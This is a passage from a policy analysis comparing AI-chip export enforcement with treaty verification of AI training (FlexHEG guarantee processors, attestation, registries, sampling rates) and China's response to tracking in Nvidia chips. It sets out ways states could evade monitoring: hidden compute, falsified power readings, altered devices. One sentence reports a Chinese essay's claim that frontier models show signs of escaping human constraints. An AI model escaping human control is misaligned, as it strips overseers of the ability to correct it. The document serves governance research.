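A trial would also not include a seller with a reason to ignore diversion. Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, held up shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of getting the holds lifted and Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor. If that is true, the company's controls detected the problem and its own executives overrode them. This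 is a serious objection to the company certifications that drafts of the Chip Security Act would accept, and a reason for BIS to assign auditors itself instead of letting sellers choose from an approved list.

A seller can misjudge a customer without any conspiracy. Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026) describes testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer. An inspector who arrives after such a sale may be the first person with both the duty and the independence to ask questions.

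The case also showed that inspections can come too late. The alleged $510 million in diversions took a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and the audit followed in August. CNAS's sampling plan would also have been slow. It would check about 18 chips every two weeks, and if 10,000 out of a million were missing, each round would have only about a one-in-six chance of selecting a missing one. Sampling at that rate works well for detecting large-scale smuggling within months, after it has happened. To stop a shipment, BIS would need to concentrate its requests on new, large orders from little-known buyers.

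Prosecutions give a biased picture of smuggling because they include only people who were caught. In this case, surveillance cameras had filmed the preparations for the Commerce Department's visit. More careful smugglers may have left no such record and may use methods that no court has heard about. However, all smugglers have to hide from the police as well as from inspectors, which a government concealing its own chips would not have to do.

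## What a treaty would need from chips that export enforcement does not

Export enforcement requires little more than confirming that every exported server is genuine and in the right building. A treaty inspector would also have to find out what the servers had been computing and whether the government had others hidden elsewhere. Two technical proposals from 2025 describe how rival governments could check this, and a 2026 study sorts the measures in eight treaty proposals by the problem each addresses.

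### FlexHEG: a second processor that keeps receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, called a guarantee processor. This design is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret key. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses in it.

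An owner can use these signed records, or receipts, to prove that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing much else. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^25 operations, and a company trains a model on three groups of chips that do 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations. The guarantee processors add up the receipts, get 9 × 10^24, and sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10^25 operations. The inspector sees only that statement. Other receipts could show which data a model was trained on, or that a company ran the finished model only with certain safeguards.

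A receipt for one model does not rule out a second, secret one. To rule that out through compute accounting, the company would produce receipts for everything its chips did in a given period and show that the total, including idle time, matches what the chips could have done. This fails if the company can do part of the forbidden work on other computers and bring in the results disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem open but probably solvable. They also accept that a chip cannot detect intent. A model that searches software for security holes may do the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the holes or exploit them.

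*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), one of the eight treaty proposals, describes FlexHEGs as "conceptual" and recommends working in parallel on simpler mechanisms, such as licences that a chip needs to run. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider versions that modify existing chips with added hardware, firmware or software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one retrofitted version would take less than two years to design and test. Petrie and colleagues expect that very high physical security and the more sophisticated checks will take several years.

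### Six layers: four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a declaration. Each government, or each company under it, reports its large collections of AI chips and what they have computed. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, and the computing that matters is what they could do over several months. The other side then has to establish four things:

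1. The declared work took place as declared.
2. That work obeyed the treaty.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no other large collections of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to fake, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore want each claim backed by several independent kinds of evidence, which they call layers. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to copy samples of the data passing between them and the other to measure things like power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

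The outside devices would be used together with re-running parts of the training. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on separate computers and check whether the result roughly matches the later copy. This would make it hard to declare a harmless training run that never happened, although a developer might still design data or code to fool the test.

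A treaty that only capped how many chips each government may own would need only the fourth claim, because nobody would have to know what the chips were doing. Location checks developed for export enforcement would help most with this kind of treaty. But Koopmanschap and Barten found that all four proposals that set numerical thresholds limit the computing used in a training run. A treaty with that kind of limit would also need the other three claims.

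### The taxonomy: how chips could escape control

Koopmanschap and Barten identify three problems a treaty must address. Chips in a monitored facility could do forbidden work, new chips could fail to reach a monitored facility, and existing chips could sit in a hidden one. They place export controls and chip registries under the problem of new chips, so by their scheme, stopping smugglers is direct practice for one of a treaty's three main tasks.

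Verification at monitored facilities would combine cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip functions and the re-running of declared work, with inspectors on site at first. If doubts remained, the inspectors would have the facility's electricity cut off. Finding hidden facilities is much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive appearance. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it.

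The study assumes that the measures work and examines where they would stop working as the treaty's limits tightened. It does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Of the eight proposals it compares, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include on-chip verification mechanisms, so experience with inspections might help more treaty designs than experience with chip features would.

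### The two sets of needs compared

The table compares export enforcement with a treaty that limits training. Such a treaty would also cover chips that never leave the country that made them.

| | Export enforcement | Treaty limiting AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Fact to be proved | The chip has not gone to a barred place or user | All large-scale computing stayed within the limit |
| Opponent | A smuggling firm | A state, perhaps helped by its chip designers and cloud companies |
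| Error that matters most | More false alarms than BIS can investigate | A missed violation large enough to train a banned model |
| Who must believe the result | BIS | Rival governments |
| Secrecy required | Business and customer records | Models, training methods and military work |
| Response to a violation | Penalties, prosecution, an end to sales | Questions, closer inspection, pauses, then sanctions or withdrawal |

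Export officials care what a chip is used for, but they mostly check through paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, though they rate this method's effectiveness as low. It could expose a furniture importer that orders chips for medical research, but not whether a real AI company had trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations or 2 × 10^25. A treaty might allow the smaller training run and ban the larger one.

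A smuggling firm also has fewer ways to cheat than a state. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly relied on replica servers and a "friendly" auditor. A state could order its chip designer to add a hidden function, its data centres to run secret work and its electricity company to falsify the power readings. Baker and colleagues note that ordinary computer security usually assumes at least one of these parties is honest, but in the problem they study, all of them may be working together.

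Missed chips could also matter more under a treaty than under export enforcement. If a location check had stopped nine tenths of the estimated 450,000 chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, BIS would rightly have called it a success. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people still succeed. But the remaining 45,000 chips would be enough for four training runs at the lower end of Barnett's range, so a treaty with the same detection rate could fail.

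The accounting error a treaty can allow depends on its limit on training compute. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, does about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 96 percent of these, the owner may have hidden about 4 × 10^23. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten list bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which hidden work at this rate would reach in less than three months. Two other proposals set the ban at 10^27, which would take this one site about 200 years. A state could combine hidden work from many sites, so even the looser limit would need careful accounting.

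Accounting for 96 percent would be hard using only measurements from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips may use from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their capacity, depending on the work, and that power use is an unreliable guide to how much useful computing they do. The researchers expect outside measurements to suit treaties that can accept large margins of error.

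A treaty might not have to convince every member directly that the others are complying. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the rivalry between stronger ones. For example, Brazil might believe that China was complying because the United States had strong reason to look for a violation and had not reported one. This works only if the United States trusts its own checks and Brazil believes it would report a violation.

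Secrecy is harder to preserve under a treaty than under export enforcement because treaty inspectors need to examine an AI company's most valuable assets, such as its trained models. A rival that copied a model could use it immediately. The location of a data centre is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. To protect the more sensitive information, the inspector in the FlexHEG example learns only that the total was below 10^25.

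Finally, a treaty needs a quicker response than export enforcement does. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors brought charges about ten months after the largest alleged shipments. That delay may be acceptable in a criminal case, but it is long enough to train a frontier model. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple game-theoretic model in which a treaty is stable if the others would detect cheating soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race at 75 percent or less. This assumes that each side sees at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without a treaty and values winning less than 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

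A rough calculation shows why fast detection matters. If the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth at most 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a government would gain almost nothing by it. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50 percent, cheating would be worth only 0.68. Real governments' preferences are less tidy, but they would probably care about the same things.

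Baker and colleagues propose that governments faced with an unclear result first ask for an explanation. The governments could then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, and ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. BIS can skip most of these steps because it can refuse the next export licence.

### Whether an export mechanism needs foreign trust

Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the FlexHEG study, that hardware for enforcing one country's export controls "need not be internationally trustworthy". They add that foreign trust would probably still help trade.

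For most of the export checks now in use or before Congress, only BIS has to believe the result. It does not matter whether smugglers trust the mechanism, and honest customers need only accept it as a condition of getting chips, as foreign neoclouds seem likely to do with Fleet Intelligence.

It holds less well when the customer can buy other chips. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about a possible backdoor in the H20 without needing proof that one existed. Malaysian companies have less choice today, but that could change if Chinese chips improve and carry no American tracking. Lost sales could then weaken enforcement too, because BIS cannot track chips that America did not sell.

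If BIS can enforce its rules without foreign trust, neither BIS nor Nvidia has much reason to earn it, which weakens the claim that export controls are a testbed for treaty verification. Earning that trust would mean showing chip designs to foreign engineers and giving up sole control of the keys that approve firmware. BIS could use a mandate to catch smugglers for ten years without anyone taking either step. Petrie and colleagues would still accept existing hardware as a stopgap in an emergency, partly because years of use would have exposed many of its faults.

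### Identity keys and attestation

Chip identity keys could use the same mathematics under a treaty as under an export rule, because digital signatures would be just as hard to forge. But different people would have to create and control the keys, because the US government could order Nvidia to certify keys for chips that don't exist. One computer could then pose as thousands of idle chips while real chips trained a banned model. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in China.

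Baker and colleagues would have the parties secure key generation and revoke the designer's usual authority to approve firmware on its own. The parties would also have to check that the chip's circuits match the published design. Engineers can do this by taking apart a sample of chips layer by layer and photographing each layer under an electron microscope. This destroys the chips and can be slow, because a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. It also does not reveal whether the published design contains a backdoor, so experts from both sides would have to examine the design too.

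Attestation would need a larger redesign. Baker and colleagues suggest that treaty partners could create the reference values for firmware together, by simulating a correct start-up in a secure environment, instead of relying on the chip designer's values.

Attestation would have to cover the chip's work as well as its firmware. Part of the technology for this already exists in confidential computing, a security feature in some chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on secret data and receive only the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Companies developed it largely because customers wanted to protect their data and models, so a treaty could benefit from it even if export mandates added nothing.

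Existing versions probably could not withstand attacks by a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions and related security hardware. Makers can fix some faults with new firmware, but others are permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That cost is a strong reason to put the verification hardware in a separate device.

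Rivals could then each supply half of that device. In one version Aarne and Petrie describe, all data would pass through two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. They suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure, perhaps by placing one side's enclosure inside the other's. An exporter enforcing its own controls already trusts its own processor, so it would have no reason to add a Chinese one.

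### Registries and landmark servers

A registry is the part of an export system that could carry over to a treaty with the fewest changes. The basic entry would still be a serial number, an owner and a location. The routine work of recording sales, repairs and scrapped chips would also stay the same, and an agency that had done it for several years would know where errors usually come from.

The treaty's registry would have to cover much more than an export register. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories, some of the machines inside them, data centres, and powerful chips without FlexHEG hardware. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each. At a factory, for example, they would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips. An export register does not need most of this because it begins when a chip is about to leave the country.

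An export mandate that began now would help with future chips but would do little for those already sold, unless BIS applied it retroactively. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million from sales records.

A treaty could use the same timing method, but the landmark servers would need better protection against tampering by the country that hosts them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a landmark could be a FlexHEG device, so that tampering with it would destroy its key. They also describe a more private form of the check, in which the chip uses timing to measure its own distance from the landmark and signs a statement that it is in a permitted area, without revealing where.

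Petrie and colleagues point out that checking location requires a reliable identity key and no other FlexHEG functions. That makes the check easier to introduce, but a location mandate could therefore succeed completely without anyone building a guarantee processor.

### Tamper evidence and auditors

Simple tamper evidence would also work for a treaty, since seals, cameras and random visits work in much the same way whoever orders them. Aarne and Petrie would add a log of every time the device was switched off, because a cheat would probably have to disconnect a chip before opening it. The owner would have to explain each shutdown.

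Seals that deter a reseller may not stop an intelligence agency. Treaty hardware also has to protect its owner. An American company, for example, would want to know that a Chinese-approved sensor in its data centre contained no hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues would let the owner scan the devices, take some apart, oversee their manufacture and limit what the devices can transmit. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure would be especially hard to agree on, because engineers can prove mathematically that some software is correct but have no equivalent proof for a physical enclosure.

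Auditors who have worked for BIS would bring useful skills to a treaty, such as choosing a random sample, reading a rack of serial numbers and recognising a replica. But no rival would accept auditors who answered only to Washington. They would also have to work under stricter supervision. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors at all times, and Baker and colleagues expect something similar in data centres.

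An auditor who examines a secret training program might remember what it contained. One solution is to show auditors only a pass or fail result, but then they couldn't investigate anything odd. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the audits, because operators can erase an AI's memory afterwards. Both sides would first have to agree that the AI auditor was honest, which may be no easier than agreeing on a human auditor.

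### What export enforcement would leave unbuilt

The largest missing part is a reliable way to measure how much computing went into a model. Export enforcement might produce one, because under the remote-access rule of November 2026 American officials care how much computing a foreign data centre supplies to Chinese companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, and signed readings from a meter on the chip would be useful evidence in such an audit.

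BIS can probably rely on cloud companies' billing records, which already show roughly how much capacity each customer rented. Those records would be much weaker evidence under a treaty, because a government could tell the cloud company what to write. They also don't show whether a customer used the rented chips to train one large model or to answer millions of small requests.

A treaty might also need trusted clusters, Baker and colleagues' term for small groups of computers where inspectors can re-run declared work. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected side would control everything that left the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such jointly trusted infrastructure "a tall order". BIS does not need these clusters because it does not have to repeat anyone's training run.

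BIS also does not need to check Nvidia's production for secret changes ordered by the US government. Aarne and Petrie propose that a treaty body test a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If a government had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. For 10,000 altered devices, enough for a frontier training run, the chance would be more than 99.99 percent. The testers would still have to recognise the alteration. But one altered device may be enough to steal a model, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

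A treaty would also need separate programmes to search for hidden data centres and protect whistleblowers. Export investigators use informants too, but a treaty would have to protect people who reported their own government. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not easily stop an employee from speaking. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, which suggests how many people might know about a violation. That number could fall as AI does more of the work.

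Little money has gone into solving these problems. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025. At the top of that range, the two years total $14.1 million, about 3 percent of the $450 million requested for BIS for 2027.

Governments might need less new hardware if they gave inspectors more access to data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a fairly simple arrangement in which groups of, for example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text needed to answer users' questions, but not the data that thousands of chips must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors could check much of this by looking at the cables, but each government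 would have to admit its rival's inspectors to buildings that BIS has never had a reason to inspect.

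## China's response to tracking in Nvidia chips

A treaty that limited AI training would fail unless China agreed to some form of inspection. China's reaction to American chip tracking is therefore the most direct evidence on the backlash claim, which holds that mandates make their targets less willing to accept verification. The strongest reaction came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip made for Chinese customers. But since then, China has reportedly held back Nvidia chips that no law requires anyone to track, and has protested against American controls that don't involve tracking.

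### The bill and the summons, May to July 2025

Nvidia developed the H20 after the United States tightened its export controls in 2023. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20 as well, and Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion as a result. The first versions of the Chip Security Act followed in May. In July the US government promised to let H20 sales resume, while the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Transformer, called for officials to explore location verification for advanced chips. By the end of July Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

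On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes most of the regulator's statement. The CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

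English versions of the statement differ on whether the experts said that Nvidia's chips already have tracking technology. In the translation by Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the experts revealed that the technologies "are already mature". In the version that the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), they revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking". Technologies can be mature without being in the H20, and the CAC published no evidence that the chip contained them.

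The CAC also did not name the experts. It may have meant those who agreed with Representative Bill Foster earlier that year that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking. If so, Beijing believed, or at least found it useful to quote, an argument intended to convince Congress that tracking was practical. Transformer concluded that the legislation appeared to have fuelled the Chinese concerns.

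### Nvidia's denial and the commentary around it

Nvidia answered within a day. In a statement to China Daily, the company denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" them (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*). In a later statement, it added that the chips had no kill switches and explained why it thought both backdoors and kill switches were a bad idea.

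Nvidia's denial answers the charge of remote shutdown better than the charge of tracking. A delay-based location check needs neither access to a chip's data nor control over its work, so the denial could be true even if a landmark server could locate the chip. Four months later, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which locates chips in roughly this way.

The charge of remote shutdown also had technical problems. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, was "skeptical" that Nvidia had built in a deliberate backdoor, and pointed to the lack of detail in the announcement. Commenters on Schneier's post noted that a GPU sits inside another computer and normally does not handle network traffic itself, so an owner who blocks outside connections would also block a shutdown command. A designer could avoid this by making the chip stop unless it regularly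 received permission to continue, but then every chip in an isolated data centre would stop working and the owner would soon notice.

Chinese commentators supported the regulator but were more careful about the facts than the headlines suggested. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, said in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that summoning a company over security was normal international practice. He predicted serious damage to Nvidia if its chips really did have backdoor risks.

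Some Americans had raised similar worries two months before the summons. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that any system for tracking chips would become "an immediate cybersecurity vulnerability" that attackers could manipulate, and might broadcast the locations of sensitive sites. Because Hoefer was defending neither China nor backdoors, his argument suggests that a Chinese regulator could also hold this view sincerely.

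### What China let its companies buy

Chinese authorities also discouraged purchases of the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. The advice was strongest for government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

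Washington later allowed sales of the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20. In January 2026, according to press reports, China approved H200 purchases by three companies. If China's objection was to American hardware as such, this was a considerable softening, since both chips are from the same company and generation.

Despite the approvals, Reuters reported in early November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not cleared them for import. Neither government had confirmed this, nor had Nvidia. If the figure is right, China was keeping out more chips than the estimated 450,000 smuggled in during 2024 and 2025.

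A 2026 commentary in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *中国“不买”英伟达芯片，美国人急什么* ("China 'isn't buying' Nvidia chips, so why are Americans anxious?"), defended China's caution about buying Nvidia chips. It argued that buyers need a supplier Washington cannot cut off, and that the United States hopes to slow Chinese chip development by selling older products that keep Chinese companies tied to Nvidia. The commentary did not mention tracking or backdoors. The newspaper could have cited the H20 affair, but evidently thought its other arguments were stronger.

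### November and December 2026

On 3 November 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a Financial Times story that Nvidia was requiring some data-centre partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for fair, transparent and non-discriminatory cooperation, according to the business newspaper National Business Daily (每经网) in *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (2026).

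China reacted more sharply to the new American rule on remote access. On 17 November the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its laws to dealings between other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day but also asked for talks. Its statement, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and disrupting supply chains.

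On 30 November, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. On its face, the requirement also covers any neocloud in China that bought Nvidia chips legally. The nearest thing to an official Chinese reply came on 3 December, when Agence France-Presse asked the foreign ministry about Jensen Huang's reported admission to Congress that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Mao called China's position on American chip controls "consistent", according to the Chinese news account 政知见's *美议员称黄仁勋在听证会上承认，英伟达有一些芯片被转移到中国* (2026). The question was not about Fleet Intelligence, and Mao did not mention it.

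Two days earlier, the Chinese technology news site 快科技 had described the requirement rather calmly. In *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), it told readers not to think of Fleet Intelligence as a GPS locator built into the GPU or as a remote-shutdown system. Ansari's prediction of a backlash from importing states rests mainly on remote control, which the site distinguished from a location tool. The CAC, however, has not endorsed that distinction.

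China's official complaints in late 2026 concern lost access, discrimination and supply chains, whereas the CAC's 2025 complaint concerned surveillance and sabotage. They differ partly because they came from different agencies, and a commerce ministry can be expected to focus on trade. But if tracking were China's main grievance, an actual tracking requirement should have drawn a stronger public response than a bill Congress had barely considered. The requirement was only five days old by 5 December, so a response may still come.

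### Four explanations for the same events

Besides the tracking plans, at least three things could explain China's behaviour: it wants to support its own chipmakers, it is bargaining over trade, or it already feared American hardware before the bill. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Event that fits best | Event that fits worst |
|---|---|---|---|
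| Backlash against tracking | Objections name the tracking plans and grow as the plans advance; untracked chips remain welcome | The CAC cited US lawmakers' call for tracking | China reportedly held back H200s that had no tracking mandate |
| Support for Chinese chipmakers | Limits on legal Nvidia imports, with exceptions where Chinese supply falls short | The H200s held in Hong Kong | Protests against losing rented Nvidia chips abroad |
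| Bargaining over trade | Complaints peak around negotiations and fade after concessions | The commerce ministry's threat before a summit | The summons came after Washington had allowed H20 sales |
| Older security fear | Concern before May 2025, and the strictest rules for sensitive work | Notices that were strongest for government and security work | Reports of banned Nvidia chips in a state-owned company's network |

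The CAC's statement is good evidence for the backlash claim because the regulator mentioned Congress when it could have summoned Nvidia on security grounds alone. But a government that already wanted fewer Nvidia chips in the country would also have found the bill useful and cited it in the same words. Seeing China treat tracked chips worse than untracked ones would help distinguish these explanations. That comparison was impossible while no chip carried compulsory tracking, but Nvidia's new requirement may provide it. If Beijing told Chinese neoclouds to refuse Fleet Intelligence while letting other companies install the same chips, the objection would clearly be to the tracking.

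Support for domestic chipmakers explains more of China's purchasing decisions than concern about tracking does. It explains why China would turn away a legal chip with no mandated tracker, and why it might still let three companies buy some while Chinese factories could not meet demand. Transformer reported in 2025 on efforts to triple Chinese AI chip production the following year, which suggests that domestic supply was inadequate.

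The switch to Chinese chips is already under way. A December article republished by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. It adds that the AI company DeepSeek has released production-grade code for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that its competitor MiniMax designed its M4 model with Chinese chips in mind. The article attributes the change to uncertain supply after the remote-access rule. American restrictions are therefore driving some of the shift that observers might credit to Chinese industrial policy.

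China's protests of 17 November suggest that Beijing wants to decide for itself how fast its companies give up American chips. Industrial policy alone does not easily explain them, because the remote-access rule would make it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand, which should send more business to Huawei.

Bargaining explains those protests better. They came days before Xi Jinping was to host Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, with a trade truce due to expire in January (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A government preparing to negotiate would be expected to threaten countermeasures while asking for talks. The 2025 summons had similar timing, coming days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington reversed its ban on the H20 (Chen 2025, *For Nvidia*).

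The bargaining explanation fits poorly with that reversal, because China had just received the concession. China may have wanted to show that a weakened chip was of little use to it, as a way of asking for a better one. But the CAC's statement made demands only of Nvidia, not of the American government. Trade talks between the two countries were also so frequent that almost any Chinese action would have fallen near one.

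China's security concerns predate the Chip Security Act. The three laws that the CAC invoked took effect between 2017 and 2021. In May 2023, two years before the bill, the CAC barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on security grounds. The H20 notices were similar, with the strictest advice for uses where a hidden function would do the most harm. If the aim were only to help Huawei, officials would have had less reason to single out sensitive work, although government buyers are also the easiest customers to redirect to Huawei.

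Reports of banned Nvidia chips in Chinese institutions weaken this explanation a little, because engineers who seriously expected a remote shutdown would presumably avoid such chips. A Tom's Hardware headline from autumn 2026, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, concerns one of Nvidia's most advanced products. In November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for defence research, had reportedly bought. Mao was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). However, a university laboratory may ignore the regulator's advice or run the chips without an outside connection.

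The security explanation and the backlash claim are also compatible. Chinese officials who had distrusted American hardware since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 could now point to a bill in Congress that would require what they feared. The bill would then have strengthened an existing suspicion but not created it. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger one that critics of mandates would like to make. The purchasing decisions would probably have been much the same without the bill, since the reasons Chinese commentators gave in 2026 would all still have applied.

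### Refusing an American tracker and refusing verification

Even a sincere and lasting refusal of American tracking would not show that China refuses verification. The CAC objected to functions that a foreign company might operate under a foreign government's orders. In a mutual system, China would help design the equipment, hold some of the keys and receive the same information about American chips. A government could consistently reject the first arrangement and accept the second, and some states drew a similar line over nuclear safeguards. The United States would surely refuse to let Huawei monitor data centres in Virginia, but that refusal would not show that it opposed arms control.

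The CAC demanded documents about how the chip worked instead of accepting Nvidia's word. A treaty inspector would begin the same way. But documents could not settle the question, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides take sample chips apart. China has an interest in such examinations as long as it uses American chips, with or without a treaty.

China's objections to tracking in Nvidia chips could still affect its response to treaty verification. When considering a treaty, Beijing would probably consult the officials and engineers who investigated the H20, and they would remember that American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as ready for use. The H20 affair makes China more likely to insist on jointly built hardware, as Aarne and Petrie feared. That would add years to any treaty timetable, even if China agreed to verification in principle.

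### What Chinese officials and scholars say about verification

Chinese official writing now treats the dangers of advanced AI as serious, which is the first condition for wanting a treaty. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan on how to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance (青原, 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. He or she also warns that during an intelligence explosion, when AI drives its own rapid improvement, systems might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone.

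Qing Yuan also makes what amounts to an official version of the backlash claim, arguing that "certain countries" have repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls and that the resulting loss of trust between major powers has made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The complaint is about the controls as a whole and does not mention tracking, so removing the location checks while keeping the export bans would do little to meet it. Better tracking might even help if it allowed Washington to relax some bans, as the bill's sponsors suggest, though the sponsors have in mind customers friendlier to the United States than China is.

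The essay's proposals come in its last part, which the journal's website, 求是网, reissued as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). They include red lines that nobody may cross, and a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. "Technical monitoring" could mean many things, but the author does not say who would monitor whom and proposes no scheme for mutual verification. Elsewhere the essay defends each state's right to choose its own form of regulation, which is in tension with allowing foreign inspectors into data centres.

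It does suggest that, because rival blocs will not agree on everything soon, governments should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust through practical projects. Counting a rival's AI chips is among the most sensitive forms of AI cooperation, so it would come near the end. Barnett wants governments to start with the chips and secure them before they scatter. The two approaches could conflict even if both governments wanted a treaty, because the number of unregistered chips would grow while they worked on subjects like disaster relief.

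Other Chinese publications also favor modest first steps. An opinion article in China Daily proposes technical safety standards as the minimum that states could agree on, with civil aviation as a model. That model is demanding, because an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026), from the University of Hong Kong, recommends joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious users and more academic exchange. According to the Qiushi essay, export controls have delayed joint risk assessment, among other activities.

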